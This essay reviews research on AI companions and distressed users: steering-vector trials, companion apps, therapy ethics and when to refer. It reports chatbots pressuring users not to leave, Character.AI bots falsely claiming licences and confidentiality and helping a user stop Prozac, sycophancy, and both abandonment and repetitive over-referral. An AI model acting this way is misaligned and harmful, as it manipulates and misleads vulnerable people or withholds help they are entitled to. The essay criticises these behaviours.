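Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people sometimes go on wanting things they enjoy less and less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with AI. The study enrolled a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults to talk with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

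The researchers randomly varied how relationship-seeking the model was, meaning how much it joked, claimed feelings and experiences, talked about itself and showed a personal interest in the user. They did this with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its replies toward a trait. Multiplying the vector by a larger number strengthens the trait, and multiplying it by a negative number produces the opposite, which in this case was a formal and distant manner.

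The five strengths ranged from −1 to +1. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and to talk to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 points |
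| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful the model was, average over the month | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

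The gap in engagingness narrowed because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the formal ones, at about the same rate. Preference training usually relies on ratings collected after single conversations, when the relationship-seeking model is most appealing, so it would overvalue this style.

Separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. Meanwhile, their sense that it understood them declined. But the trial measured distress with a single statement about feeling sad that the week's conversations were finished, and people can feel sad when something enjoyable ends without being dependent on it. The trial could not show whether anyone found it hard to stop, because the researchers paid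 participants to come back.

Engagement and attachment peaked when the model was steered toward warmth at a strength of 0.5, and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28. Stronger steering also made the model more sycophantic in separate tests, so the results may partly reflect flattery.

The researchers also looked at individuals and found that 23.0% came to want the model more while liking it less. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more showed this pattern, which implies rates of roughly 25% for the relationship-seeking version and 21% for the other. When the researchers compared relationship-seeking conversations about personal matters with relationship-avoiding ones about policy, they found one extra case for every 11 people.

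The classification counts any upward or downward trend, however small, so the 23% is not a rate of dependence. Liking fell for about 41% of participants and wanting rose for about 68%, so if the two were unrelated, about 28% would show both. The difference between the randomized groups, though modest, is better evidence that the model's manner matters.

A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session and answered a follow-up about a month later. At the end of each study, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. After a month of conversations, 44% did so, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of the single-session group. The researchers drew both groups from the same pool but did not assign people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

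The paper's statement that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit also depends partly on this comparison. In the randomized part, people had equally good emotional health whether they used the relationship-seeking or the relationship-avoiding version, which could happen if both versions helped or neither did. People assigned to personal topics also ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned to policy.

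### What heavy use shows

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an MIT–OpenAI trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. In the revised analysis, these assignments had no significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

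Heavy use may have harmed participants, or loneliness may have led them to talk to ChatGPT more. Randomization cannot show which, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, found the same link between very high use and self-reported signs of dependence, both in the trial and among ordinary users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. A developer could reasonably treat heavy, emotional use as a reason to ask someone how they are doing, but not as proof that they should stop.

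### Apps that discourage goodbyes

Some companion apps pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user of six apps, say goodbye after four exchanges, and record 200 replies from each app. In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional pressure, such as "You're leaving already?" or a hint at something still unsaid. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, never did this. It is the wellbeing app that Cachia and colleagues tested with students. The abstract gives a rate of 37% and describes 1,200 farewells, but the rate excludes Flourish and would be 31% with it included.

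The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 US adults after a 15-minute chat with an AI companion. People who received a plain goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the companion wrote "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The paper's headline figure is up to 14 times as much engagement, but people stayed less than a minute and a half longer.

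Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. In a sample of people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite. In a later experiment, the "one more thing" message made people no more inclined to abandon the app than a neutral goodbye did, while "I exist solely for you" made them much more inclined to. The "one more thing" message, which held people longest, would therefore be hard to detect from complaints or cancellations.

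The companies behind these apps sell companionship and have a commercial reason to prolong conversations. The results don't show that general-purpose assistants also prolong conversations, but developers can easily check by having a simulated user say goodbye a thousand times and asking raters to count how often the assistant tries to delay the user's exit.

### When a model disappears

Companies can also fail users by ending support without warning. De Freitas and colleagues recall that users reported something like grief when the company behind Replika removed the app's erotic role-play feature. OpenAI faced a similar reaction in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Some users had treated GPT-4o as a companion or substitute therapist, and they called its successors cold, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). OpenAI temporarily restored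 GPT-4o for paying users, then ended developers' access to it in February 2026.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar. Others complained about losing a tool they worked with, or about having no say. One person wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the model to a friend and "cried all morning". Indifferent users had little reason to post, so this evidence cannot show how common the distress was or how long it lasted.

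OpenAI also had good reasons to replace GPT-4o, which endorsed delusions far more often than GPT-5.4 in Moore and colleagues' replay test. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Strong attachment therefore makes a faulty model harder to remove, which is another reason not to encourage such attachment.

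A therapist who has to stop seeing clients gives notice and helps them find someone else. A company replacing a model could likewise announce a date, explain the change, let people save their conversations and keep both models available for a while. If the model is dangerous, the company may have to shorten that period or restrict the model first, but it can still tell people what is happening and where to find support.

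### Designing support that can end

The best-supported choice is to make an assistant less relationship-seeking. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, this made the model somewhat less appealing at first, but people found it equally helpful and their emotional health was no worse. Developers need not make an assistant as cold as possible. Among people who said goodbye to the most distant version, 15.8% felt more negative toward it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

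Fading means giving less help as a person needs less. In the first week after the breakup, an assistant might plan the woman's evening with her in detail. A few weeks later it could ask for her ideas before suggesting any, and later still it might only ask how her own plan went. She should be able to ask for full help at any time, and the assistant should resume full help if she gets worse. No trial appears to have compared an assistant that fades its emotional support with one that doesn't.

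Fading support works only if the person learns to do the task. In *Barriers and enablers for young people, parents and therapists undertaking behavioural activation*, most young people found eight sessions for depression about right, and one said they got her to the point where she "could start to help myself a lot more". The experiments on delegated mental work in Diel and colleagues' review suggest that an assistant can instead leave people less able to do a task themselves. But many users only want an email written, and an assistant that turned every request into a lesson would be tiresome. It makes more sense to teach when the person wants to manage alone, or when the same difficulty keeps coming back.

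An assistant can also encourage users to contact other people. The Flourish app does this, but its trial tested the whole app, so it cannot show how much the encouragement contributed. Encouragement is more likely to be useful if it is specific. For example, the assistant could ask whether the friend the user mentioned on Tuesday is free this weekend. Repeating "talk to someone you trust" every night would probably achieve little, and could hurt a person who has nobody to talk to.

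Finally, an assistant could agree on an ending in advance. It might suggest working on the breakup for six weeks and then reviewing whether she still needs the conversations. There seems to be no trial of this either, but it would be reasonable to run one. Researchers could randomly assign users to open-ended support or a planned ending, then check some months after the ending who was coping better without the assistant.

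However, a person with a chronic illness, a severe disability or a lifelong psychiatric condition may benefit from support for decades. Therapists limit treatment mainly because other people are waiting, and that reason does not apply to software. In *Schema therapy for borderline personality disorder*, 22 patients (61%) were dissatisfied with the length or frequency of their therapy, including one who said she could not undo 40 years in a year and a half. Half of the 22 found two years too short and struggled as the sessions became less frequent.

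This is a good objection to fixed time limits and to treating long use as a fault. Indefinite support is not dependence if it keeps serving the person's wellbeing. It still needs occasional review, since support that helped in the first year may be keeping someone at home by the third. The user also needs a plan for losing access, because no company can promise to keep a model running for 40 years. If someone expects to rely on an assistant for a long time, it would be worth writing down what helps early on and making sure another person knows about it.

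## Professional boundaries and dual relationships

In therapy, a dual relationship is one in which a professional has a second role toward a client, such as friend, lover or business partner. Therapists can lose their license over some dual relationships. An AI assistant that someone relies on for years will probably also have more than one role. It may listen to the user's troubles, help with their taxes, recommend purchases and, in some products, flirt with them, while the company behind it earns money from their subscription or attention.

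### The clinical rules and their reasons

The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2002), whose latest amendments took effect in 2017, binds the association's members, and licensing boards can also adopt it. The association is revising the code, and the new version was still a draft in August 2026, according to its convention program, *Ethics Committee Presents*. The table summarizes the main rules on boundaries and the usual reasons for them.

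| Subject | What psychologists must do | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple relationships | Refuse a second role that could foreseeably impair their judgment or lead to exploitation or harm | A therapist who also employs a client may avoid a hard question to keep him at work |
| Conflicts of interest | Refuse a professional role if a financial or other interest carries the same risks | The client can't tell whose interest the advice serves |
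| Exploitation | Never exploit people over whom they have authority | Clients reveal their weaknesses and may come to depend on the therapist's opinion |
| Sexual intimacy | Never have sex with a current client, or with a former one for at least two years | The client's feelings may come from the treatment, and refusing could cost her the therapist |
| Confidentiality | Protect what clients tell them, and explain the limits at the outset | Clients who fear exposure hold back |
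| Competence | Work only in areas they are trained for | Clients usually can't judge the quality of their care |

Under the code, a second role with a client is not unethical if there is no reason to expect harm from it. For example, a therapist in a small town may have to buy bread from a client.

### Crossings and violations

In 1993 the psychiatrists Thomas Gutheil and Glen Gabbard distinguished boundary crossings from boundary violations. A crossing is a departure from usual practice, such as attending a client's graduation, and may be harmless or even helpful. A violation is a crossing that harms or exploits the client, such as borrowing money from her. Therapists also watch for a series of small crossings, such as late appointments followed by gifts and then dinners, because violations often begin this way. Most crossings, however, lead to nothing worse.

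The idea of a boundary crossing is hard to apply to an assistant because nobody has settled what its usual practice is. A therapist who answers messages at 2 a.m. is making an exception for one client, but an assistant does it for everyone. A more useful test is whether a behavior harms or exploits the user.

The same words can also be acceptable from a therapist and wrong from a chatbot. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) quotes a psychologist who might tell a sleepless client, "I've had some sleepless nights myself." This is usually a mild and kind boundary crossing when a therapist says it, but a chatbot would be inviting the user's trust with a false claim about an experience it never had.

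### Fifteen complaints from practitioners

Iftikhar and colleagues followed seven peer counselors trained in cognitive behavioral therapy for 18 months, from May 2023 to October 2024. The counselors wrote prompts telling language models to follow this therapy, tried the models on themselves in 110 sessions and met regularly to discuss the results. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions, which the researchers made by taking public transcripts of sessions with human peer counselors and having a model write the counselor's replies.

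The researchers sorted the practitioners' observations into 15 kinds of ethical violation and matched the violations to professional standards. Some concern the quality of the therapy, such as lecturing the client or agreeing with harmful beliefs. The violations most relevant to professional boundaries are faking empathy, posing as a companion, working beyond one's competence and abandoning a client.

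The paper lists fifteen categories of violation but doesn't report how often each occurred. The models tested ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3, and all have since been superseded. No patients took part, and the simulated client's lines came from old transcripts, so the client could not react to what the model wrote. The study is a good source of things to test for, but it doesn't support the paper's broader claim that psychotherapy cannot be reduced to a language task, because it didn't measure how clients fared.

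The practitioners' objections to empathy also went too far. They objected to phrases such as "I understand", and all of them considered it unethical to prompt a model for human-like warmth and self-disclosure. But telling a woman that it makes sense to be exhausted after three nights without sleep is a statement about her situation, and it is true whether a person or a chatbot writes it. A rule can ban invented experiences and declarations of love without banning validation.

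In one simulated session, a user wrote at 3:30 a.m. that days like this were lonely and too depressing. The model replied that it could not provide the help she needed and told her to talk to a professional or someone she trusted, but it named no service. A psychologist called this abandonment, because the user had been describing rejection and the model rejected her again. The model followed the rule on competence but broke the duty not to abandon a client. It could have met both by explaining its limits, giving her a crisis line and continuing to talk with her.

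### Five "therapists" on Character.AI

*No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) reports a test by two American consumer groups, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. A researcher chose five of the most used therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI, all created by users. The researcher posed as an adult who was taking the antidepressant Prozac and distrusted their psychiatrist, and had one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character.

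One character falsely claimed to be licensed. Another said "I've been there too" about medication that did not seem to fit. All five characters promised confidentiality when the researcher asked whether they would share what the user told them, although the company's terms allow it to distribute and commercialize what users write. The psychiatrist character included the exception that real clinicians make for a risk of harm, which made its false promise more convincing.

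Two characters first advised the user to involve their doctor but eventually gave them a plan for coming off Prozac. One of them later wrote, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." When the user first brought up stopping the medication, this character had asked about side effects and whether the doctor knew, but fifteen messages later it was praising the user's bravery.

The platform also sent emails saying "Therapy bot sent you a message", with a link back to the conversation. The psychologists' code forbids them to solicit business in person, uninvited, from clients who are vulnerable to undue influence. An email can put similar pressure on someone who is lonely or distressed, even though it is not an in-person approach.

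Character.AI displays a permanent notice that users should treat everything a character says as fiction, and its rules forbid characters that give medical advice. A notice can do little when the character claims to be a licensed therapist. One tester held one conversation with each character, so the test cannot measure how often these failures happen. It also did not compare the characters with general-purpose assistants, and its script steered each conversation toward stopping medication.

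### Which rules an assistant can follow

Some of the rules apply to AI assistants almost unchanged. An assistant should not claim a license it does not have or promise privacy that its company does not provide. It should also treat people alike whatever their sex or religion. One of Iftikhar's peer counselors found that a platform flagged messages about female abusers but not similar messages about male abusers, though the cause may have been the platform's moderation rather than the model.

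The rule against romance also applies to a general-purpose assistant talking to someone in distress. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, romantic exchanges were associated with longer conversations and claims of sentience. Companion apps are a harder case because adults choose them for romance. If a user of such an app becomes suicidal, the chatbot should drop the romantic role without becoming cold or ending the conversation. The two-year rule for former clients has no obvious equivalent, since an assistant that remembers a user's divorce is still her confidant a month later.

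The code's guidance on multiple relationships needs more adapting to fit AI assistants. A therapist can decline to be a client's accountant, but an assistant is useful mainly because it does many jobs. A user would gain nothing if it refused to help with her taxes because she had cried to it the night before. Assistants can still use the code's test of whether the second role makes the first one worse or exposes the user to exploitation. Helping her study for an exam would usually pass that test.

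An assistant supplied by a user's employer might fail that test. When a third party requests a service, psychologists must try to clarify at the outset who the client is and how the information may be used. The equivalent would be to warn an employee, before she describes her drinking, that her employer may be able to read the conversation. If psychologists can foresee that money will limit treatment, the code also requires them to discuss this as early as possible. Likewise, before a free user starts on a painful subject, she should know that she may reach a message limit.

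Other rules depend on a license that a board can take away. It can suspend a psychologist who works beyond the competence gained through education and supervised experience, but an assistant has no license to suspend. The draft revision, also titled *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), lists artificial intelligence among the areas where the code applies. Under the draft, psychologists who help create conversational AI should make reasonable efforts to keep it consistent with the code's principles, but the association cannot enforce this provision. Even a binding version would cover only a company's psychologists, who might not be the ones deciding what the assistant optimizes.

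### The company's second role

Like a therapist, the company that runs an assistant is both a helper and a business. Therapists earn more when treatment lasts longer, but their ethics code allows fees as long as both sides agree on them early. The important questions are how much the company's income depends on things that are bad for the user, and whether the user can see this dependence.

A company that charges a fixed monthly subscription wants users to renew but gains nothing directly from longer conversations, since every extra reply uses more computing power. It can still profit if users feel unable to cope without the product. Advertising creates a stronger conflict of interest, because income can rise with both the time users spend and how much they reveal.

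Hengesbach and Winters report that Meta has used the content of chatbot conversations on its platforms to target ads since December 16, 2025. In January 2026, OpenAI announced plans to show ads to free users of ChatGPT. Hengesbach and Winters warn that nothing stops OpenAI from letting advertisers target people by what they tell the chatbot, but they don't report that it does.

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she has not slept since her breakup, and an advertisement for a dating app appears beside the reply. A label shows her that the advertisement is paid, but not whether the company that runs the assistant chose it because of her breakup. A paid recommendation within the reply would be worse. Psychologists may not accept payment simply for making a referral, and the company has the same conflict of interest if its assistant recommends an online therapy service that pays it for each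 new customer.

Companies may also train their models on conversations. Hengesbach and Winters cite Stanford research that found all six leading US developers did this, some of which let users opt out. Psychologists who write publicly about a client must disguise the person or get written consent, unless the law authorizes the disclosure. A total ban on using conversations for training would make it harder for developers to find out how their assistants fail distressed users. Asking for separate permission to use personal conversations, and removing identifying details, would be closer to the clinical rule.

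### Should companies owe users loyalty?

A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act in another person's interest within a relationship of trust, as a lawyer must for a client. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued since the mid-2010s that some online companies should be "information fiduciaries". People give these companies sensitive information, cannot see what happens to it and have little choice but to trust them, much as they do with doctors and lawyers. Balkin concludes that the companies should owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. He accepts that these duties would be narrower than a doctor's and that companies could still make money from data.

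The argument applies better to assistants than to many of the services Balkin had in mind. Distressed users reveal a great deal, and they also ask for advice and often follow it, as Luettgau and colleagues found in their trial.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that company directors already owe a duty to shareholders. A company that earns its money by holding people's attention and selling advertisements would have to give up income its shareholders expect in order to be loyal to users. A doctor may occasionally be tempted to order an unnecessary test, but such a company faces the conflict in its main business. Khan and Pozen feared that lawmakers would settle for a duty weak enough to leave that business alone and neglect stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies.

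Balkin replies that a statute can settle the legal conflict. Directors have no duty to break the law for profit, so a company that must be loyal to its users can obey just as it obeys a limit on pollution. This seems right, but the financial incentive remains. A company told only to be loyal will tend to interpret loyalty in whatever way costs it least, and outsiders would struggle to prove that interpretation wrong. Specific prohibitions, such as a ban on using what people say in emotional conversations to target advertisements, would be easier to enforce. Hengesbach and Winters propose a broader ban covering all chats.

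### What an auditor could check

An auditor can't observe loyalty, but can test for particular breaches of it:

| Duty | Possible check |
|---|---|
| No false credentials | Ask whether the assistant is licensed, early and late in long conversations and while it plays a therapist |
| No false promises of privacy | Compare its answers about confidentiality with the company's terms and actual data flows |
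| No romantic role toward a distressed user | Have simulated users express both distress and attraction, and count the replies that return the attraction |
| No commercial use of distress | Inspect what data the advertising system receives, and test whether recommendations change when a commission is at stake |
| No pressure to return | Count the notifications and emails that follow conversations about distress |
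| Equal treatment | Send the same message with the person's sex or religion changed |

The auditor would need the company's records for some of these checks, because conversations alone can't show how the company chooses advertisements or which measures it uses to approve a new model. Tests can miss rare failures, and an update can introduce new ones, so the auditor would have to repeat the tests after each update and review users' complaints as well.

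Iftikhar and colleagues propose certifying AI systems marketed for mental health, with regular audits, penalties and a trained professional who always monitors conversations for signs of distress. One model they suggest is the US approval route in which a manufacturer shows that a new medical device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale, but a general-purpose assistant has no obvious product to be compared with. Constant professional monitoring is feasible for a trial the size of Therabot's, but for an assistant with hundreds of millions of users it would take an enormous staff, and people would have to accept strangers reading their most private conversations.

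## When to engage with distress and when to refer

No professional watches most conversations with an assistant, so the assistant has to respond on its own when a user is upset. It can engage by listening and helping with the problem, and it can refer the user to a professional, a service or people they know. Deciding what to do is easy in an emergency such as an overdose, when the assistant should tell the user to call for help at once. It is harder with grief, loneliness, low mood, panic and quarrels, because most people get through them without professional help but some don't.

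### Two errors

An assistant engages beyond its competence when it keeps handling a problem that needs someone with more skill, more information or more power to act. If a woman's husband threatens her and controls her money, and she asks an assistant how to argue less with him, advice on speaking more gently could keep her in danger. Other users may spend months in pleasant conversations while a treatable depression gets worse.

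The opposite error is to refer someone who needed the assistant to listen. If a widower mentions that evenings are hard and the assistant replies with a list of therapists, he may conclude that the subject is unwelcome and not raise it again with anyone.

| Distress | What an assistant can usually offer | Signs that the person needs someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Grief | Listening, help with letters and arrangements | Still struggling to function many months later |
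| Loneliness | Conversation, a plan to see somebody | Dropping the contacts they still have |
| Low mood | Help choosing one small activity for tomorrow | Low on most days for two weeks, with little interest in anything |
| Panic | Company and slow breathing until it passes | Chest pain or fainting that no doctor has checked |
| Conflict | Rehearsing a difficult conversation | Fear of the other person, threats, control over money |

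A developer could try to set a threshold for referral by weighing the two costs. Let p be the probability that the person needs more than the assistant can give, E the cost of missing that need, R the cost of sending away someone who only needed to be heard, and u the share of people who act on a referral. Sending people away is then the better choice when:

p > R / (R + u × E)

If E is 20 times R and everyone acts on the referral, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. If only one person in five acts on it, the threshold rises to 20%, because most referrals then prevent nothing. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the assistant must choose between listening and referring. If it keeps listening while it refers, R is much smaller, and so the threshold for suggesting outside help is far lower.

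### The case for engaging

People who want assistants to engage with distress point out that professional care is scarce, that many people are ashamed to ask for it, and that some confide only in the chatbot.

Mental health care is in short supply, at least in the United States. Vecchione and colleagues cite an average wait of 48 days for behavioral health services in 2025. Hindustan Times cites survey data in which just under half of psychologists had no openings and more than a third did not take insurance. People need something while they wait, but that doesn't show that a general-purpose assistant meets the need, and Luettgau and colleagues' trial found no lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies. The shortage of psychologists is also no reason for an assistant to avoid suggesting a family doctor or a friend.

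One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants felt judged by real people even while knowing that those people weren't judging. Another said friends get tired of someone who is always complaining. Everyone in the study already used an assistant for support every week, so the interviews explain why such people prefer an assistant but not how common these feelings are.

Most of the young chatbot users in RAND's survey had told nobody. This is a good reason for an assistant to continue the conversation and to help the person tell somebody else, since otherwise nobody would notice if things got worse.

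### The case for referring

The main arguments for referring are that an assistant cannot assess people properly, does not follow up and owes them no duty of care.

An assistant lacks much of what a clinician uses to assess a client, such as the client's face and voice, and this also makes it harder to know whom to refer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 99% of these users and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag about 149 people and wrongly flag about 999, so only 13% of those flagged would be flagged correctly. OpenAI compares this problem to medical testing for rare diseases. An assistant that abruptly changed its manner whenever a user was flagged would mostly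 do so with people who were not planning suicide.

Lack of follow-up is a stronger argument for referral. A counselor can phone to ask how the week went, while an assistant usually waits for the user to come back. Memory helps it recognize a continuing problem, but only if the person returns.

Therapists owe their clients a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them. It is less clear what an AI company owes its users, and pending lawsuits may help settle this. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), a court has coordinated a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. If nobody at the company has such a duty, that is a reason to connect a distressed person with someone who does, and giving them a phone number does this only if they call.

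### Whether people act on a referral

Many people don't act on a referral. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research on suicidal crises. When people search online about suicide and see a crisis line, only a minority call it, and many patients discharged from emergency care don't attend their follow-up appointments. People with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. People dealing with grief or loneliness may respond differently, since the suggestion is often to call a friend.

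*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) describes people who had used AI during a mental-health crisis. A substantial number then took a positive step, such as contacting a professional or a peer, but the study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the AI contributed. Another 16% went to sleep. One of them was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline" and did not call one. The paper counts going to sleep as de-escalation, which seems fair for that night but doesn't mean the person was safe the next day.

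There is less evidence on how an abrupt referral affects people. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that a scripted refusal can do harm when it cuts off someone who had felt understood, but the argument is conceptual. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals. Participants rated refusals, including replies that redirected the user, on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average rating of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the midpoint of 4. Participants rated the short-term effects worse (3.49) than the long-term ones (4.07).

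These ratings don't show that refusals usually do serious damage. Only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal themselves, so the ratings are mostly opinions about other people's experiences. The researchers took the examples from news reports and Reddit, where most of the experiences people describe are bad.

Asking people what keeps them from contacting a crisis service seems to make a referral more effective. In a randomized trial on the online peer-support service Koko, published in 2019, Adam Jaroszewski and colleagues tested a short automated exchange that addressed people's reasons for not contacting one. Those who received it were 23% more likely to report using a crisis service than those who received the usual referral. This is a relative increase based on self-reports, but the exchange is easy to add.

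### When the user says no

Nepal and colleagues tested how chatbots respond when someone declines a referral. In September 2026 they ran 150 scripted conversations with each of 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, the mildest being a wish not to wake up and the most severe an intention to act that day. The user then declined each referral, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", and finally changed the subject to medieval history.

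Every conversation included a referral, nearly always in the first reply, but the chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after the user refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals. For each of the five chatbots tested in two versions, the newer version stopped sooner.

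Good care seems to require both asking about users' safety and referring them to outside help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept referring users but asked about their safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. The four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal but rarely referred users to anyone else. Chatbots that stopped referring sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what was keeping the user from seeking it.

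Nepal and colleagues stopped counting at the first reply without a referral, so their measure understates how persistent some chatbots were. A chatbot that paused to ask a question would score the same as one that dropped the subject for good. About half of all conversations contained a new referral after the user changed the subject. The researchers also tested models without the instructions and safety features of the consumer apps. Because no real users took part, the study cannot show how persistent a chatbot should be.

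### Five weeks after a funeral

Suppose a man's mother died five weeks ago. At midnight he writes to an assistant that he keeps replaying their last phone call, which he cut short, and that he can't face writing a letter her pension provider has asked for. The assistant could reply, "You couldn't have known it was the last call, and I can see why it comes back at this hour. Would you like to tell me about her, or shall I draft the letter now so you can send it tomorrow?" The reply doesn't include a referral because guilt and poor sleep are common five weeks after a death, and a helpline number might suggest that something is wrong with him.

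Three weeks later he writes that he has missed six days of work, drinks to get to sleep and ignores his sister's calls. The assistant should now suggest he get help from someone else, without ending the conversation: "This sounds more serious than when we wrote that letter. I think you should see your doctor this week, because I can't examine you, and I won't know how you are on Friday unless you tell me. We can keep talking tonight too. What would make it hard to book?"

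He answers that he doesn't want pills and can't bear to explain it all from the beginning. The assistant can tell him that he is free to decline medication and offer to write a four-line summary for him to hand to the doctor. It can also draft a text to his sister asking her to call tomorrow. This combines listening, practical help and referral in steps small enough for him to take that night.

Later he writes that he wouldn't mind not waking up. The assistant should ask directly whether he is thinking about killing himself. A 2014 review by Tommaso Dazzi and colleagues found no study in which asking significantly increased suicidal thoughts, though people often worry that it will plant the idea. If he says no, the assistant should still give him a crisis line and encourage him to contact his sister that night. If he says he has a plan or the means nearby, it is an emergency, and the assistant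 should urge him to call emergency services or a crisis line immediately, get away from the means and have somebody with him. It should stay in the conversation while he does. If he refuses to call, it should ask why, suggest an easier step such as texting, and bring up calling again.

The second stage is probably the easiest to miss, because each message could look like ordinary grief and the signs may be spread over several conversations.

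### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version, since revised) says the model should not diagnose people or recommend specific treatments. It should gently encourage further support when appropriate, but "never change or quit the conversation". One example of a bad reply to suicidal thoughts says only that the model is not a therapist and gives a hotline. In another example, a user feels a little lonely, and the approved reply offers to talk without mentioning outside help. Users can override most of this guidance, but the ban on encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania is fixed, as is the instruction to advise immediate help in imminent danger.

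Under Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm, Claude should remain supportive while encouraging contact with trained helpers and trusted people. A separate classifier scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with local helplines. Because the banner supplies the number, Claude's reply can focus on what the person wrote. Nepal and colleagues left the banner out of their test, so their results may understate how much help users see. One drawback of such broad detection is that the banner also appears when people write fiction about suicide. Anthropic's help page also offers a digital safety plan, which is a short personal guide for getting through moments when suicidal thoughts return.

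### The companies' own results

OpenAI's October 2025 report describes an update to GPT-5 that was developed with more than 170 clinicians. Clinicians compared the updated model's replies with those of GPT-4o, and an automated test compared the updated model with the previous GPT-5.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as clinicians judged | Automated score, before and after |
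|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The percentages in the second column are small, but OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the shares stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent and 630,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations could change the estimates considerably.

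The improvements are relative to each comparison model on difficult cases, so they don't show how often ChatGPT replies badly in everyday use. Clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies, which limits how much a score above 90% can mean. OpenAI defined the desired behavior, chose the test cases and published the results itself.

Anthropic's results show that responding well throughout a conversation is much harder than responding well to a single message. Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk but in only 86% of longer scenarios. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.1, were 97.2% and 56%, so a test of single messages would have missed most of the improvement. Opus 4.5 also responded appropriately 91% of the time when continuing real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly,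 compared with 36% for Opus 4.1.

Both companies mostly test for dangerous replies, and their figures show little about people referred away unnecessarily. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests, but those requests concerned topics such as suicide-prevention research. Giving a lonely user an unwanted list of therapists would not count as a refusal.

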